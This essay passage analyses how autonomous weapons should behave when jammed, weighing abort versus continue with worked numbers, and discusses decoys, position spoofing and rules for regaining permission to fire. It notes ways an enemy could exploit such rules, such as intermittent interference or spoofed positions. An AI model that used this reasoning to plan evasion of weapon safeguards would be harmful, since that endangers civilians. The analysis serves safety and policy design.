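If a weapon always aborts when jammed, an enemy can protect any target with a cheap jammer. This sanctuary objection is the strongest argument against a cautious default, and rough numbers show to what extent it holds.

Suppose that a weapon hits the right target on 80% of flights when nobody jams it, never hits a wrong one, and meets jamming on 60% of its flights. If it aborts whenever it is jammed, only the other 40% of flights can succeed:

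0.4 × 80% = 32% correct hits.

Now suppose that it continues when jammed, and that jammed flights produce 50% correct hits, 20% wrong hits and 30% misses. The totals become

32% + 0.6 × 50% = 62% correct hits, and 0.6 × 20% = 12% wrong hits.

Continuing nearly doubles the correct hits, adding 30 per hundred flights, but it also adds 12 wrong ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong hit does less than 30/12 = 2.5 times as much harm as a correct hit does good. If an aborted weapon can fly home, and saving it is worth a tenth of a correct hit, the limit falls to 2.

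The 60% figure doesn't affect that limit. However often jamming occurs, the choice on each jammed flight is between hitting nothing and taking a 50% chance of a correct hit with a 20% chance of a wrong one. Under heavier jamming, the army as a whole loses more by being cautious, but no single doubtful shot becomes more justified. People who argue that weapons must continue because an enemy jams everywhere have shown that the problem is large, but they still need to show that a jammed weapon hits the right things.

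The limit does depend on the quality of the remaining evidence, which varies from flight to flight. Suppose the weapon's camera has a clear view of an operator-marked target on half of the jammed flights, and these produce 70% correct hits and 4% wrong ones. The other half, with a poor view, produce 30% correct hits and 36% wrong ones. The average is still 50% correct and 20% wrong. The last three columns give the net value of 100 flights, measured in correct hits, if a wrong hit does 2, 10 or 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

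| Default when jammed | Correct hits | Wrong hits | Cost 2 | Cost 10 | Cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | 32% | 0% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Continue | 62% | 12% | 38 | −58 | −178 |
| Continue only with a clear view | 53% | 1.2% | 51 | 41 | 29 |

Continuing only with a clear view keeps most of the extra hits and avoids nine in ten of the wrong hits. It does better than continuing blindly in all three cases, and does slightly worse than aborting only when a wrong hit is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good. The earlier example of a planned strike near civilians used that ratio, so jamming does create something close to a sanctuary there.

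If an enemy jams every flight, a weapon that always aborts achieves nothing, while the selective weapon still scores 35% correct hits and 2% wrong ones. The enemy would then add smoke to spoil the view, though smoke takes more effort and is harder to keep up than a radio signal. The selective weapon's advantage also depends on its ability to tell a clear view from a poor one, which attacks on confidence are meant to destroy.

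### Making a weapon fire

An enemy may want a weapon to fire at the wrong target. Russia mixes unarmed decoys with its attack drones to draw Ukrainian fire, a tactic AP investigated in *Operation False Target*. Anokhin estimates that about 40% of the drones Russia launched in 2025 were decoys. On the night of 5–6 December, Russia launched 653 drones, of which about 300 were armed.

Suppose the defenders have interceptors for 400 of the 653 drones, every interceptor hits, and they cannot tell armed drones from decoys. They would stop 61% of each and let about 116 armed drones through. Now suppose they wait for one extra look, which correctly classifies four in five of each type. If they fire first at the 311 or so that look armed and use the remaining interceptors on the others, about 44 armed drones get through. Even under a mass attack, a short hold can therefore let fewer armed drones through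 than firing immediately, provided the drones do not slip past during the hold.

A decoy uses up one of the defender's interceptors, but an enemy who causes a weapon to attack a school bus does its owner far more harm, through the deaths and the loss of support at home and abroad. The enemy could do this by parking military vehicles among civilian ones, by falsifying a drone's position so that the area it treats as approved covers a village, or by making civilian vehicles look hostile to software. The first is an old practice. The published cases of spoofing in Ukraine involve diverting weapons away from their targets, and none establishes that anyone deliberately sent them towards civilians.

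No single default protects against both kinds of attack, because an enemy can easily stop a weapon that always aborts and misdirect one that always continues. A commander can still consider which mistake would help the enemy more. That is usually an abort if the target is a lone tank in a field, but it may well be an attack if the target is a truck in a market.

### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

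Interference also stops, sometimes because the enemy switches it off. In an August 2026 Modern War Institute article, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli asks what should happen then. A weapon that loses its link and its satellite position correctly gives up its permission to attack. If it then briefly receives a clean position, and its software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that one reading restores full permission. The enemy can choose when to supply that reading.

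Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permission to fire immediately when required evidence fails, and regain it only after stronger evidence has accumulated, because "one clean frame should not automatically erase thirty seconds of corrupted evidence." This stronger evidence could be good readings that persist, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination.

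The simplest danger is rapid switching, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". It can happen when a confidence score flickers around its threshold from one video frame to the next. Engineers prevent this in other machines with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching off and on. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so that it doesn't keep clicking on and off at 20. Similarly, a drone might lose permission to fire when its confidence falls below 95% and regain it only after five seconds above 98%, so a score that flickered between 93% and 96% would never restore it.

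Requiring sensor readings to stay clean for a set time before permission to fire returns is a strong protection against chance. Suppose that a jammed sensor gives a falsely clean reading in one second out of ten, at random. If a single clean reading restores permission, the chance of wrongly restoring it within half a minute is 96%. If the rule requires five in a row, the chance over the same period falls to about 1 in 4,000. But an enemy who knows the rule can satisfy it by stopping the interference for six seconds. A required time therefore helps much less against deliberate deception than a second source of information that the enemy does not control.

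Slow recovery also has a drawback that Oktenli's article does not work through. Suppose a weapon loses permission to fire as soon as interference begins and needs ten clean seconds to regain it. An enemy who interferes for one second in every ten can then keep it from firing indefinitely. If permission returned as soon as the interference stopped, the weapon would have it for nine seconds out of ten. Oktenli rightly notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate, and uses this to argue against quick recovery. But the same point counts equally against slow recovery, which lets an enemy protect an area with intermittent interference alone.

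Two other parts of the proposal reduce this problem. First, a weapon loses only the permissions whose evidence has failed, so a radio pulse would not stop an attack that depends on the camera. Second, some types of target could stay eligible while several independent onboard sensors agree, and others would need fresh confirmation from outside.

The other is a useful degraded mode, in which the weapon carries on with other tasks after losing permission to attack. This makes an abort less wasteful, but those tasks also need reliable evidence. Even flying home can be risky. By Iran's account, the RQ-170 ended up in its hands because the drone tried to return to base. If a drone's satellite position is suspect, it could navigate by tracking its own movements instead. At the drift rate quoted for Russian weapons, it would be about 4.5 kilometres off after 140 miles, which is too inaccurate for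 landing on a runway but accurate enough for crossing a border.

The Russian drones that circle until their fuel runs out also need a limit on how many times they may recover from a lost signal. If a drone returned to base after its third loss of signal, Russia would still lose the attack but would have a better chance of keeping the drone.

Oktenli would also tie a recovered permission to the evidence it was based on. If the target track, the navigation solution or the software version changes before the weapon fires, the permission lapses. If a truck drives behind trees and a similar one comes out, the old permission would not carry over. On the Vincennes, a permission tied to the airliner's original track number would have lapsed when the number changed, and the crew would have had to look again.

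An autonomous weapon should keep evidence that a target is friendly through a short gap in tracking, even though evidence that justifies firing should expire quickly. The Gettysburg reportedly lost a valid friendly reply along with the jet's track.

Finally, Oktenli wants testers to attack the recovery rule. A Pentagon testing manual already calls for trials of autonomous systems under electronic attack and with deceptive inputs. Oktenli would have testers record which actions the weapon was permitted to take at every moment of such a trial, to see whether permission disappeared when it should have, returned too early, or switched back and forth under pulsed interference. Unlike a weapon's judgment about a target, its permissions are easy to score because the designers have declared in advance what they should be. The article reports no trial of a weapon built this way, so the benefit has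 been argued for but not demonstrated.

### A defence under mass attack

Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition circling near civilians, but does not specify one. The right rule depends largely on the attacker's speed, because a minute's delay in regaining permission to fire may be tolerable against a slow drone but disastrous against a missile. In one minute, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres, a jet-powered drone at 500 covers about 8, and a missile at 300 metres per second covers 18.

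Ukraine's recent results suggest that defenders have little margin against faster drones. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukrainian forces shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds and neutralised 91% of the other drones in one week in late November 2026. By the outlet's count, 255 jet-powered drones got through, compared with roughly 70 of the others.

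In a hypothetical attack, 20 missiles arrive, one every 30 seconds for ten minutes. The defence can engage each missile only briefly and stops 90% of those it engages. The enemy causes six short bursts of interference, and each one removes permission to fire. If permission takes 30 seconds to return, the defence cannot fire for three of the ten minutes, and six missiles arrive unopposed. If it takes 3 seconds, the expected number of unopposed missiles is 0.6. The slower return therefore lets about five more missiles through, which would kill roughly 290 people at 60 deaths per missile.

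Slow recovery would have to prevent mistakes on the same scale. If a typical mistake kills two aircrew, slow recovery would have to prevent about 145 friendly shootdowns in one attack, which is absurd. If the mistake is shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board, preventing one is enough. The same recovery rule can therefore restore permission to fire too quickly near an airport and far too slowly over an empty sea.

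A defence could apply different rules to different objects. After interference, it might regain permission to fire almost at once against anything flying faster and steeper than an aircraft could, if a sensor unaffected by the interference confirms this. For slower objects near a flight path, it would wait until it had observed them for longer or an operator had answered. The safety of the faster rule depends on the measurements used to decide which objects it covers. The computer of the Patriot that shot down the Tornado mistook a descending aircraft for a missile.

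Before an attack begins, commanders can also make it safer to restore permission to fire quickly. If they close the airspace to civilian flights, as Iran failed to do before Flight 752, there will be no airliners for an air-defence unit to hit if it regains permission too soon. Commanders also need to plan how to lift restrictions, since limits like those the Air Force put on Patriot in 2003 were still in force 14 years later.
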